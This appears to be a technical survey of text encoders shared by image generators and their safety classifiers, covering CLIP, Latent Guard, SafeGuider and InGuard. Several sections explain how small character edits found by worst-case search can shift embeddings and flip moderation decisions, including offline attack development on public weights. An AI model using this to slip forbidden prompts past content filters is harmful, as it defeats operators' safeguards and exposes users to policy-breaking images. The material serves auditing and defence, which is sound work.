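# Text encoders shared by generative models and moderation classifiers, and the adversarial weaknesses they pass on

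## What a text encoder does for a generator and for a safety classifier

A text encoder is a pretrained neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In many image generators, the network that produces the image receives only the vectors that the encoder made from the prompt. Some moderation classifiers, the models that decide whether a prompt or an output breaks a content policy, also work from such vectors, and a few use the same encoder as the generator. Sharing an encoder lets engineers add a safety check with little extra computation, but it also creates a common point of failure. A one-character change in spelling can greatly change the encoder's output, and this affects every component that uses it.

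It is still unknown whether a small edit of this kind can also flip the safety decision. How much that matters depends on how widely developers share encoders and whether they can find and repair the weakness without generating images.

### From a prompt to a picture

The notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* walks through the code of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released generator, and shows how the text encoder processes the prompt "A picture of a puppy." First, the tokenizer, a fixed procedure, cuts the text into units (tokens) from a set vocabulary and gives each one its number. "Puppy" is token 6829, "picture" is 1674, both occurrences of "a" are 320, and the full stop is a separate token. The tokenizer has a single token for each of these common words, but it usually splits a misspelled word into several. It then adds a start marker, an end marker and enough padding to fill 77 positions.

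Next, the text encoder looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The 77 sums pass through a transformer, a network whose layers let each position take in information from others. In this encoder, a position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions, so the output vector at "puppy" reflects that word and the words before it. The transformer produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, about 59,000 numbers for six tokens of actual text. The encoder's output for a text is called its embedding, and these 77 vectors are the per-token form of the embedding.

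Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching version of the same notebook, covers the rest of the run. The image network starts from random noise on a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, a compressed stand-in for a 512 × 512 picture. In each of 30 steps it predicts the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts part of it. The network makes that prediction twice per step, once with the prompt's embedding and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

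noise = noise(empty) + 7.5 × (noise(prompt) − noise(empty))

A decoder finally turns the grid into pixels. The program encodes the prompt once, before the loop, and all 30 steps reuse the embedding, so an error in it affects every step.

The embedding enters the image network through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) brought into this family of generators. With z for the current state of the image grid and c for the per-token embeddings, a cross-attention layer computes

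softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q are a learned linear transformation of z, the keys K and values V are learned linear transformations of c, and d is the length of a query vector. Each location in the picture gets a weight for each of the 77 text vectors and takes in a weighted mixture of them. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a survey of image generators, describes the effect as a soft alignment between the text and regions of the picture.

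### CLIP, cosine similarity and the pooled embedding

Stable Diffusion typically takes its text encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) notes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. A text encoder and an image encoder were trained together from scratch, each producing a vector of the same length. For each batch of N pairs, the training program computes the similarity of every text with every image. This gives N² values, or over a billion for the batch size of 32,768. The program then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score high and the other N² − N combinations score low. The loss is the average of two classification errors, one for picking the right text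 for each image and one for picking the right image for each text.

The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the result. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. The embedding shift measures how much an edit changes the encoder's output. It is either the amount by which the cosine similarity between the original and edited texts' embeddings falls below 1, or the plain distance between those embeddings.

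This training includes no step that teaches the encoder to represent a misspelled caption like the correctly spelled one. Radford and colleagues varied the images by random cropping but only lower-cased the texts. Any tolerance the encoder has for typos probably comes from typos that happened to be in the captions.

CLIP needs a single vector for the whole caption, called a pooled embedding, to compare the caption with a picture. It takes the final-layer vector at the end marker, normalises it and projects it into the space that texts and images share. The end marker is a sensible choice because information in this encoder only flows forward, so no earlier position can draw on every word. A code example from AdapterHub, a software library, retrieves both the per-token and the pooled output from one run of the encoder. Pooling can also average over all positions. According to a forum answer,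 *Last hidden state vs pooler output in CLIPVisionModel*, the two methods give similar results for CLIP's image encoder.

Generators differ in which form they use. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists no pooled embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.4 through 2.1, whose image networks receive text only as per-token vectors. The SDXL model itself joins the per-token outputs of two CLIP-type encoders and also uses the pooled embedding of the larger one. A classifier can use either form too. If a classifier uses the pooled vector and a generator uses the per-token vectors from the same encoder, a typo may change one form more than the other.

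Radford and colleagues give CLIP's text encoder a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a maximum length of 76, but Hugging Face's CLIP documentation lists 49,408 and 77. Anyone auditing a system that uses this encoder should therefore take the sizes from the released files.

### Where a safety check can sit

An operator can check the raw prompt, the embedding or the finished picture. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) surveyed companies' practices and found that they disclosed little, though some appeared to combine several checks.

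The simplest check on the raw prompt is a list of forbidden words, which takes almost no compute but fails on paraphrase. A language model that judges the prompt handles rewording better, but the one in Liu and colleagues' comparison had seven billion parameters and took 0.383 seconds per prompt. A classifier on the finished picture judges the actual result, but only after the operator has generated it, which takes Stable Diffusion on the order of seconds.

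The check on the embedding runs after the encoder and before the image network. Since the generator needs the encoding anyway, the only extra work is a classifier head, a small trained part that turns an embedding into a safety score. Liu and colleagues' added component has 1.3 million parameters, against 63 million by their count for the CLIP text encoder. Comparing one prompt with 578 forbidden concepts took about 1 millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory, and the slowest configuration they timed took about 35 milliseconds. These time and memory figures exclude the encoder, which is fair only if the generator uses the same one.

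### Random typos and worst typos

Edit distance, written k and also known as Levenshtein distance, is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Planet" and "lament" are three edits apart: deleting the p gives "lanet", replacing the n with an m gives "lamet", and inserting an n before the t gives "lament". Comparing the words letter by letter would give five differences, which is why the distance is defined as the least number of edits.

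Edit distance measures changes in spelling, not meaning. Deleting the t from "planet" leaves "plane", so a generator that then draws an aircraft is correct. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in its image and retrieval experiments by excluding edits that create new English words. Without such a rule, a test counts some legitimate output changes as failures.

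Testing a classifier on random typos is very different from testing it on the worst typo. Without its full stop, the puppy prompt has 20 characters. If edits can use the 26 letters and the space, there are 520 ways to replace one character, 20 ways to delete one and 567 ways to insert one, or about 1,100 single edits. Suppose exactly one of them changes the classifier's decision. A user who makes a random typo would hit that edit about once in 1,100 tries. The classifier would therefore look nearly perfect in an evaluation with random typos, even though someone who tried every edit would always find the one that changes its decision.

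Adversarial accuracy, which measures the latter case, is the share of test items that a model still classifies correctly after the worst edit that a given search finds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured it for a large CLIP model on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, with no training on that task. The model classified 74.4% of the unedited texts correctly. When a search could change one character in each text, accuracy fell to 44.7%, a loss of about two in five of the correct answers. With four or more edits, accuracy was close to zero.

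The AG-News test did not exclude edits that make new words, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect real changes of meaning. The search also skipped some edits and may have missed the worst one, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured one. The task was sorting news by topic, while enforcing a content policy involves different categories and a different threshold. The result is therefore good evidence that the encoder is fragile, but only indirect evidence about any safety classifier.

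### The case for sharing an encoder, and the risk

The encoder f turns a prompt x into a numerical representation, f(x). The generator uses f(x) to make a picture, and the classifier head computes a score from f(x) and compares it with a threshold. Sharing the encoder saves computation. Liu and colleagues also argue that a filter with a separate encoder may pass an innocent-looking text that the generator's encoder maps close to a forbidden concept. A head on f(x) can catch that text because it uses the same representation as the generator.

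The same property creates the risk. If a small edit turns x into x′ and f(x′) lands far from f(x), both the generator and the classifier receive a misleading embedding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for edits of at most two characters that moved the embeddings of SDXL's two encoders. For two of the five captions they display, SDXL drew something completely different from the original picture. A misleading embedding can also cause the classifier to block a harmless prompt or pass a forbidden one.

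When a classifier passes a forbidden prompt, harm results only if the generator still draws the forbidden content. An edit that removes the concept from the embedding hides it from the classifier but also keeps it out of the picture, so the user just gets an odd image. A harmful edit must push the classifier's score across the threshold while leaving enough of the concept in the embedding for the generator to use. Sharing an encoder might make such edits rare, because both components lose the concept together. But it might also do little to prevent them, because the classifier head and the image network can use different forms of the embedding and weigh its parts differently. Finding out which is true requires measurement, because the architecture alone does not determine it.

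Much of that measurement can be generator-free, meaning it runs only the encoder and the classifier and produces no images. This saves a lot of computation. SDXL's image network has 2.6 billion parameters and its two text encoders have 817 million, according to Podell and colleagues. The image network also runs at every generation step, while the encoders run once. At one second per picture, generating images for all 1,100 single edits of the puppy prompt would take over 18 minutes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed a fast search on a small CLIP model at 1.83 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, which by their description of the method involves about 5,100 encodings. A test this fast can cover thousands of prompts and be rerun after every change to the classifier. It cannot show what the picture would have contained, so flipped decisions still need to be checked on a sample of generated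 images.

OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights, so anyone can download the encoder and study how it responds to changes in a prompt. Researchers can look for weaknesses in systems they did not build, and developers can test an encoder before they adopt it. An attacker can do the same on a private machine, without sending the target service any prompts that its operator might notice. A public encoder therefore remains exposed even if the operator keeps the image network and the classifier head secret.

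## Where generators and safety systems use the same encoder

A generator and a safety classifier can share a text encoder in several ways, and the risk differs between them. In the closest arrangement, the classifier computes its score from the same embeddings that guide image generation, so one bad embedding causes errors in both. In the loosest, the two models share only a tokenizer, and a typo may cause errors in one but not the other. An auditor therefore cannot tell just from the claim that a product "uses CLIP for safety" whether a misspelled prompt could make the safety check fail.

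Most of the documented cases come from two papers. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers that sort images into safe and unsafe, and described how most of them work internally. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built safety checks for five openly released generators and named the text encoder of each.

### Five forms of sharing

The closest form of sharing is a shared embedding, in which the generator and a classifier head h both use the output of one run of the encoder f on the prompt x. If f gives two prompts the same embedding, h will classify them the same way, however it is trained. The filter of Liu and colleagues and the prompt classifier of Wang and colleagues both use a shared embedding. Sharing can also be partial. SDXL has two text encoders, so a head that takes input from only one of them has no access to what the other contributes to the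 image.

An operator can also run the same weights a second time, as a filter. This has become practical because many newer generators use a large language model as their text encoder, and such a model can also answer questions about a prompt. The filter's input might be the question "Does this request break the rules?" followed by the prompt. In a model where information flows only forward, the added question changes the vector at every later token, so the same typo may affect one run more than the other. Because both runs use the same tokenizer and weights, a misspelling that the model has not learned to handle will probably cause errors in both, but confirming this requires testing both runs.

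Developers already reuse encoders for purposes other than filtering. FLUX.2 [dev], a generator from Black Forest Labs, encodes prompts with the language model Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct. According to the notes that accompany the *FLUX.2* code, users can have the same model expand a prompt before the generator uses it. That step might repair a typo, or it might misread the typo and build a whole scene around it. Wang and colleagues re-encode risky prompts, replacing one token at a time, to find the words whose embeddings need changing. An error in the encoder can therefore spoil both the decision about a prompt and the attempt to repair it.

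The generator and the classifier may also use different encoders that were fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. If fine-tuning changed both encoders only slightly, they will probably respond to a typo much as the original did. If it changed either one a lot, they may have little in common beyond the tokenizer. Fine-tuning can also change the response deliberately, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed by making CLIP's text encoder less sensitive to small edits. The main security concern is that an attacker can search for damaging edits on a public pretrained model and then try them on its fine-tuned versions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite several earlier works in which attacks developed on CLIP carried over to other tasks.

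Unlike a pure language model, CLIP has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, so a generator can use the text encoder while a safety classifier applies the image encoder to the finished picture. The two encoders share no weights. The image encoder never receives the typed prompt, so a typo cannot mislead this check directly. If a misspelled prompt for a puppy produces a picture of a teapot, the classifier evaluates the picture of the teapot.

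Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that CLIP's text and image encoders are also vulnerable separately. Only models in which they had hardened both encoders withstood both altered text and altered images. But the encoders were trained on the same image-caption pairs, so a subject with few or misleading captions may be poorly represented in both.

The loosest form of sharing is a common tokenizer. Two models with unrelated weights can split text into the same tokens, so both receive "pupppy" as the same unusual sequence. But each model has its own vectors for those tokens, and one may have been trained on more misspellings than the other, so one may recover the intended word where the other fails.

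Some generators do not depend on a single tokenizer. HunyuanImage-2.1 combines a language model with ByT5, a text model that takes raw bytes instead of word pieces. An extra letter in "puppy" adds one byte to ByT5's input and leaves the others unchanged, while the language model's tokenizer may replace one token with several.

For openly released models, an auditor can tell most of these forms of sharing apart by comparing files. Identical weights suggest that the systems either share an embedding or run the same encoder twice, and the program code shows which. Weights that have the same shape but slightly different values suggest a common ancestor. If only the vocabulary files match, the models share only the tokenizer. For a closed product, the auditor depends on what the operator discloses.

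### Documented cases

The table lists systems for which published descriptions identify the encoders used by both the generator and the safety system, along with one counterexample. The dates are for the safety system.

| Date | System | Generator's text encoder | Classifier's encoder | Form of sharing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.x with its built-in checker | CLIP, text half | CLIP, image half | Paired halves | Qu and colleagues |
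| 2022 | LAION filter for training data | No generator runs at this stage | CLIP, image half | Paired halves, if the later generator uses CLIP | Qu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Latent Guard | CLIP, text half | The same | Shared embedding | Liu and colleagues |
| 2026 | Z-Image-Turbo with InGuard | Qwen3-4B | The same | Shared embedding | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen-Image-2512 with InGuard | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same | Shared embedding | Wang and colleagues |
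| 2026 | HunyuanImage-2.1 with InGuard | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | The same, possibly without ByT5 | Shared embedding, possibly partial | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base with InGuard | Qwen3-8B | The same | Shared embedding | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | InternVL-U with InGuard | InternVL3.5 | The same | Shared embedding | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | The same five generators with a separate prompt filter | As above | mE5 or multilingual BERT | None | Wang and colleagues |

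One research team at Alibaba produced all five InGuard rows by attaching the same kind of classifier to each generator. The rows are good evidence that a shared embedding works with quite different encoders, but they don't show that the companies behind those generators run such a check in their own services.

Wang and colleagues list both of HunyuanImage-2.1's encoders, but the classifier they added may ignore the output of one of them, ByT5. The classifier has 6.8 million parameters, the same number as the one for Qwen-Image-2512, which has no ByT5. Because a classifier's size depends partly on the width of its input, the equal sizes suggest that the input has the same width in both systems. If the classifier does ignore ByT5, an edit could affect the picture through ByT5 without reaching the classifier by that route.

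Filters that rerun the generator's encoder, or that derive from the same pretrained model, are easy to build but harder for outsiders to confirm. According to the model card for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev], the repository includes filters that check both prompts and images for sexual content and copyright infringement, but the card does not name the pretrained model behind them. The prompt filter could be the generator's Mistral encoder itself, a related model or a small unrelated network, and each would require a different audit.

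The model used to evaluate a safety system may also be related to the generators' text encoders. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge to measure how often test prompts produced risky pictures, and four of their five generators use Qwen models as text encoders. Models from one developer may share training data, so the judge and the encoders could misrepresent the same subjects. However, they do not necessarily share weights, and the judge examined pictures, while the encoders processed prompts. A second judge from another developer, or a sample of human labels, would reduce the risk of shared errors.

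Prompt filters built on BERT or mE5 are the clearest exceptions, since none of the five generators uses either of these compact language models. A typo can still confuse such a filter, but the filter processes it with a different tokenizer and different weights from the generator's. Using a separate encoder requires an extra encoding pass. Wang and colleagues note that operators who need answers in real time tend to choose small encoders, which they argue are less accurate because of their limited capacity.

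### Stable Diffusion's checker and the LAION filter

Stable Diffusion's built-in checker examines each finished image before the user receives it. Like many classifiers of its time, it consists of a pretrained image encoder and a classifier head. Qu and colleagues report that its developers defined 20 sensitive concepts for it, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a CLIP-based filter for sexual content. Operators who also want to block gore or copyrighted characters have to adapt it or test it separately.

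LAION, which publishes large collections of captioned web images, uses a similar classifier at a much earlier stage. Its detector scores images for sexual content so that people assembling training data can exclude some of them. LAION used it, together with a second CLIP-based classifier called Q16, to report unsafe images in its LAION-400M and LAION-5B collections. An error at this stage changes what a future generator learns to draw, independently of any user's prompt.

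A single system can use CLIP to filter its training data, encode prompts for its generator and check its output. If CLIP's image encoder gives some type of unsafe image an embedding close to those of harmless images, the data filter may leave such images in the training set and the output checker may later pass generated versions of them. One weakness could plausibly defeat both safeguards this way, but it depends on the type of image and does not involve misspelled prompts.

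Qu and colleagues provide some evidence on how far the image encoder is to blame when such classifiers fail. They labelled about 10,000 pictures, some from LAION-5B and some from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. They then computed F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags):

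F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.833 on the web pictures but 0.727 on the AI-generated ones, which are the kind it is meant to check. LAION's detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678, and NudeNet, which doesn't use CLIP, fell from 0.650 to 0.596.

CLIP alone does not explain the drop, since the score of MultiHeaded, which also uses CLIP, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. Its developers had trained it only on unsafe pictures from image generators, whereas LAION's detector and NudeNet learned from real-world images. The labelled examples apparently mattered more than the encoder in this comparison. That is encouraging for anyone who has to keep CLIP, since retraining a small component takes far less work than replacing the encoder.

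A separate encoder does not guarantee robustness either. When Qu and colleagues used a strong search to make slight changes to the pixels, all five conventional classifiers, including NudeNet, failed on nearly every picture.

### The move from CLIP to language models

Newer generators use different text encoders, so sharing takes a different form. The encoders in the InGuard rows come from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 families, and FLUX.2 [dev] uses Mistral. All of these are language or vision-language models with billions of parameters. The Mistral encoder is about 380 times as large as CLIP's text encoder, based on Liu and colleagues' count of CLIP's parameters. According to NVIDIA's software documentation, FLUX.2 also receives 15,360 numbers per token, 20 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

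Sharing an embedding saves more compute when the encoder is large, because a separate filter of the same size would roughly double the compute needed for encoding. The likely alternatives are a much smaller filter or a second encoding pass on selected prompts only.

Older forms of sharing may disappear at the same time. A generator with a Qwen3 encoder shares nothing with a CLIP-based image checker, so an operator who replaces the generator but keeps the old checker ends up with separate encoders, perhaps without planning to. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 accept images as well as text, so an operator could use either one to encode the prompt and later to judge the result. This would bring back sharing between text and image checks in a closer form than CLIP's, because parts of the same network would do both jobs.

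Models in the same product family can use different text encoders. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] with a Mistral encoder in November 2025, followed by the FLUX.2 [klein] models in January 2026. The [klein] model that Wang and colleagues tested uses Qwen3-8B. A classifier head trained on one of these encoders will not work on the other, because the numbers in their embeddings have different meanings and the embeddings usually differ in width. Wang and colleagues had to adapt their classifiers to each generator. Likewise, an audit of [dev] is weak evidence of how [klein] responds to typos.

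A generator and a filter that share encoder weights may still use different embeddings. NVIDIA labels FLUX.2's text input "stacked" Mistral embeddings, which suggests that the generator receives the joined outputs of several layers. A filter that took only the last layer would miss part of what the generator uses. Language-model encoders also tend to surround the user's prompt with fixed text, such as system instructions and chat markers. Wang and colleagues leave these tokens unchanged when they edit an embedding. A test harness that omits the fixed text will measure a different embedding from the one in the deployed system.

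Measurements of CLIP's fragility cannot be assumed to apply to these models. A language model's training text contains far more ordinary misspelling than a collection of image captions, which might make the model more tolerant of it, but a model that can answer misspelled questions may still produce unstable embeddings. Some older attacks do seem to work even after a change of encoder. Prompt sets that researchers had tuned against older Stable Diffusion versions still produced risky pictures on the five newer generators, at rates from about 1% to 60% depending on the set and the generator.

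### How widespread sharing is

The closest thing to a count comes from Qu and colleagues, who tested five conventional image classifiers. Four use CLIP (Stable Diffusion's checker, LAION's detector, Q16 and MultiHeaded), and NudeNet does not. The other three classifiers they tested are general models that take both images and text, and at least one, LLaVA, uses CLIP as its image encoder. For their own moderation tool, the team tried three designs, two built directly on CLIP and one on LLaVA.

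Well-known research classifiers for images therefore relied heavily on CLIP. However, the sample is small, and Qu and colleagues chose the classifiers for their popularity, so "four in five" is not an estimate for deployed systems. The figure also covers only classifiers. Whether a CLIP-based classifier shares an encoder with a generator depends on the generator, and newer generators have mostly moved to other encoders. Some research groups already mix encoders by combining Q16 with NudeNet and rejecting an image if either flags it, but they do this because the two cover different kinds of content, and any benefit from separate encoders is incidental.

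Black Forest Labs' model card for FLUX.2 [dev] on Hugging Face, where developers publish open models, showed 320,657 downloads in one month. It also listed 100 hosted applications that used the model and 104 models derived from it: 65 adapters (small sets of added weights), 26 fine-tuned versions, 12 versions stored at lower numerical precision and one merge with another model. A weakness in the original text encoder could affect every derivative that keeps it. Most probably do, but each one needs checking.

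These figures are weak evidence about deployment. A single download may serve millions of users, while an automated test may download the same files every day. The family tree relies on uploaders to declare their base model, and it tracks the generator's weights but not the filters used with them. An operator can delete or replace a filter, or have people review the pictures, without changing the download count.

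Encoders are harder still to track. The files for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* include the tokenizer and text encoder (a Mistral model) as well as the image network. A user who downloads the generator can get the Mistral model without visiting its own page, so the count on that page probably misses this use. The sample code on the generator's model card instead loads the generator without a text encoder and sends each prompt to a Hugging Face server, which returns the embedding. Many users could then depend on one running copy of the encoder that none of them had downloaded.

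Direct checks would be more informative. The FLUX.2 [dev] licence requires users to run filters or review content by hand, and Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to verify that they do. If the company also recorded which encoder each filter uses and published the totals, outsiders would have a first estimate of how often FLUX.2 [dev] users run filters that share the generator's encoder.

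Less information is available about closed products. Liu and colleagues could report only that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use lists of forbidden words, and that DALL-E 3 combined such lists with a language model and an image classifier. Black Forest Labs uses in-house filters and filters from Hive and Microsoft for its hosted model, FLUX.2 [pro]. Using outside suppliers makes it less likely that a filter and a generator share an embedding, though a supplier may start from the same public model as the generator's developer.

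OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a safety system built on the same foundations as that of the previous version, Images 1.5. OpenAI runs safety classifiers on each request before it reaches the image model, and a separate multimodal model then monitors the inputs and the finished picture. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the first layer as policy checks based on a large language model. These descriptions explain what each check does and when it runs, but to work out whether a typo could mislead both the generator and its safeguards, an outsider also needs to know which pretrained model each of them uses.

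## How a classifier reads the generator's embedding

A text encoder outputs one vector per token, but a small classifier head usually needs an input of fixed size. How designers condense the token vectors determines which parts of a prompt can affect the safety decision. Latent Guard weights the tokens by their relevance to each forbidden concept, SafeGuider keeps only the vector at the end-of-text token, and InGuard averages the vectors across the whole prompt. All three methods leave the encoder's weights unchanged and train only the parts they add.

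### Latent Guard: comparing the prompt with a list of concepts

An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier learns its policy from its training examples. To block the name of a newly elected politician, an operator would have to collect new examples and retrain it. Latent Guard takes a prompt and a concept and estimates whether the prompt contains the concept, so the operator can change the policy by editing a list of concepts.

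Liu and colleagues had a language model write the training data. For each harmful concept, the model wrote prompts that include it, then rewrote each prompt to remove the concept and keep the rest. If a policy banned volcanoes, "a volcano above a quiet village" might become "a windmill above a quiet village". The resulting dataset, CoPro, covers 723 concepts and has 226,104 prompts. That total matches 56,526 prompts in four versions each: with the concept named, with a synonym, with an adversarial replacement and without the concept. Liu and colleagues trained on only 32,528 prompts that name one of 578 concepts, together with their safe counterparts, and reserved the other 145 concepts for validation and testing.

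The encoder processes the concept and the prompt separately and produces per-token embeddings for each. Latent Guard's main trained part is a cross-attention layer like those in the image network, except that the queries come from the concept instead of the picture. The keys and values still come from the prompt. If the concept is "volcano", a well-trained layer gives the token "volcano" in the prompt a high weight and "quiet" a low one. Sixteen attention heads, each with query vectors of 128 numbers, compute their own weights, and a linear layer combines their outputs into a prompt vector. Because the queries come from the concept, the same prompt gets a different prompt vector for every concept on the list. Another linear layer turns the concept's embedding into a concept vector.

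Contrastive training moves the concept vector and the vector of a matching prompt closer together, and moves other prompts away. In its standard form, the loss for one concept is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the concept's similarity to the prompt that contains it, each s⁻ is its similarity to a prompt that should not match, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest wrong matches count. In a batch of 64 concepts, each one has a single matching prompt and 127 others: 63 prompts written for other concepts, its own prompt's safe counterpart, and 63 other safe prompts. A thousand batches were enough, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

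When a user submits a prompt, the program computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the prompt vector and each concept vector on the list. It blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a prompt's distances to three concepts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The third concept triggers a block, and the margin (the gap between the deciding score and the threshold) is 0.2. To reverse the decision, an edit would have to raise that distance by at least 0.2 while keeping the other two at or above 0.5. Adding a concept to the list requires only one run of the encoder, because the program can store the concept vector and reuse it.

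In tests with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, Latent Guard classified 86.8% correctly when the prompts named concepts from its training and 86.7% when they named new ones. When the prompts used synonyms instead, accuracy was 82.8% for training concepts and 82.4% for new ones, and it was similar on adversarial prompts. On new concepts, a plain word list scored 89.5% when the prompts named them, but 48.2%, no better than guessing, when they used synonyms.

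The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random safe one. Latent Guard's AUC was 0.985 for prompts that named training concepts, but its accuracy was 86.8%, lower than an AUC that high would normally allow. Liu and colleagues used a single threshold for all the CoPro tests, and it was probably poorly placed for this one. An auditor who looks only at AUC could miss errors caused by the threshold.

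Accuracy was lower on prompts from other sources, despite Liu and colleagues tuning the threshold separately for each set. It was 79.4% on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing prompt collection, and 70.1% on a mixture of user-written unsafe prompts and ordinary photo captions. A direct safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture reached 73.7% and 65.4% on these sets, so comparing prompts with named concepts helped. But the method depends heavily on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues deleted half of them, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion dropped from 79.4% to 60.0%.

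Training on the safe counterparts improved detection on ordinary prompts more than the cross-attention layer did. Without them, the AUC for synonyms of training concepts fell from 0.914 to 0.607, while replacing cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered it only to 0.908. Paired prompts apparently teach the head to respond to the forbidden concept and ignore its setting. To make the head tolerate typos, an operator could try adding misspelled versions of both prompts in each pair.

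### SafeGuider: reading only the end-of-text token

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), built for Stable Diffusion 1.4, uses only a small part of the encoder's output. A prompt's embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, and SafeGuider reads only the one at the end-of-text token, which is 1.3% of what the image network receives.

CLIP takes its pooled embedding from the same position, the end-of-text token, because its attention mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe this token in *AEIOU* as the only one that holds the complete meaning of the prompt. Padding tokens after it can also draw on every word, but CLIP's training optimized the end-of-text embedding to distinguish one caption from another.

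Qi and colleagues also found that, in every prompt from one benign and one adversarial set, the end-of-text token attended to other tokens more than any other token did. The mask already makes this result likely, so it adds little evidence. They also measured the share of this attention that went to meaningful words such as "umbrella" rather than words such as "a". On ordinary photo captions, that share rose only from 0.813 in the first six layers to 0.821 in the last six. The case for the end-of-text token rests more on CLIP's design than on these measurements.

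The trained part, called the recogniser, is a three-layer network that turns the 768 numbers into a probability p that the prompt is safe. Prompts with p above 0.5 go straight to the image network. The training loss is

L = −(average of log p over safe prompts) − (average of log(1 − p) over unsafe prompts)

A safe prompt with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to its class's total loss, while an unsafe prompt with the same p adds about 2.3, so training strongly penalises confident mistakes. Averaging the loss separately for each class gives both classes equal weight, even if one has more examples.

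Qi and colleagues collected 19,860 embeddings: 9,275 from ordinary web captions, 8,585 from unsafe prompts with indirect wording, and 2,000 from prompts containing strings optimised by an attack program. They trained the recogniser on about 80% of these and kept the rest for testing. They also tested it on material from other sources, including photo captions from the standard image dataset COCO and four other collections of unsafe prompts. These additional tests can show whether the recogniser has merely memorised the features of its training collections.

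The recogniser wrongly flagged 0.70% of the web captions and 0.15% of the COCO captions, and missed at most 5.48% of the unsafe prompts in any collection. The COCO figure is the more reliable measure of false alarms because the web captions tested may include some from training. Qi and colleagues label that set "CCaption-9k", which suggests it contains nearly all 9,275 captions rather than the roughly 1,900 in a 20% share. Microsoft's commercial text filter had the same false-alarm rate on COCO as SafeGuider but missed many more of the unsafe prompts.

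Both sets consist of captions, most of which describe everyday scenes, so they are a weak test of how a filter handles prompts about surgery, boxing or war museums. An operator would want to allow these prompts even though they share vocabulary with violent content. A low false-alarm rate on captions is therefore poor evidence of how often a filter wrongly blocks the users it is most likely to frustrate.

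When the recogniser flags a prompt, SafeGuider edits it rather than refusing it. A search program removes tokens until the score reaches at least 0.8, while keeping the cosine similarity between the new and original end-of-text embeddings above 0.5. SafeGuider therefore uses the same embedding to decide whether to intervene, which tokens to remove and whether to accept the result. If a typo distorts that embedding, SafeGuider has no independent measure of meaning to detect the error.

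Qi and colleagues also adapted SafeGuider to FLUX.1, which uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5. The trained recogniser worked directly on the CLIP embedding. For T5, they reduced the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and trained a new recogniser. T5's encoder has no forward-only mask, so the argument about the last token does not apply to it, and the evidence that the method works well on T5 comes only from testing.

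### InGuard: averaging over the prompt

InGuard's prompt classifier uses every token of the prompt. It reduces the token vectors e₁ to e_L to one pooled embedding by masked mean pooling:

ē = (Σ mᵢeᵢ) / (Σ mᵢ)

The mask mᵢ is 1 for a valid token and 0 for padding. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 1), and are followed by a padding position with the vector (6, 9). The masked average is (2, 1). Without the mask, it would be (3, 3), and the padding would affect the result more than any token. Some generators supply no mask. For these, InGuard averages over all positions, and a test program must do the same.

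A network with shared early layers and three outputs classifies the average. Two outputs rate sexual content and gore from 0 to 5, and the third indicates whether the prompt involves one of five protected cartoon characters or some other character. If a prompt reaches level 3 for sexual content or level 2 for gore, or names a protected character, InGuard sends it to a component that edits its embedding. InGuard blocks a prompt outright only at a second set of thresholds, which vary by generator. For gore, the blocking level is 5 for Z-Image-Turbo but 2 for Qwen-Image-2512. A shift in the embedding can therefore, for example, change a block to an edit or an edit to no action.

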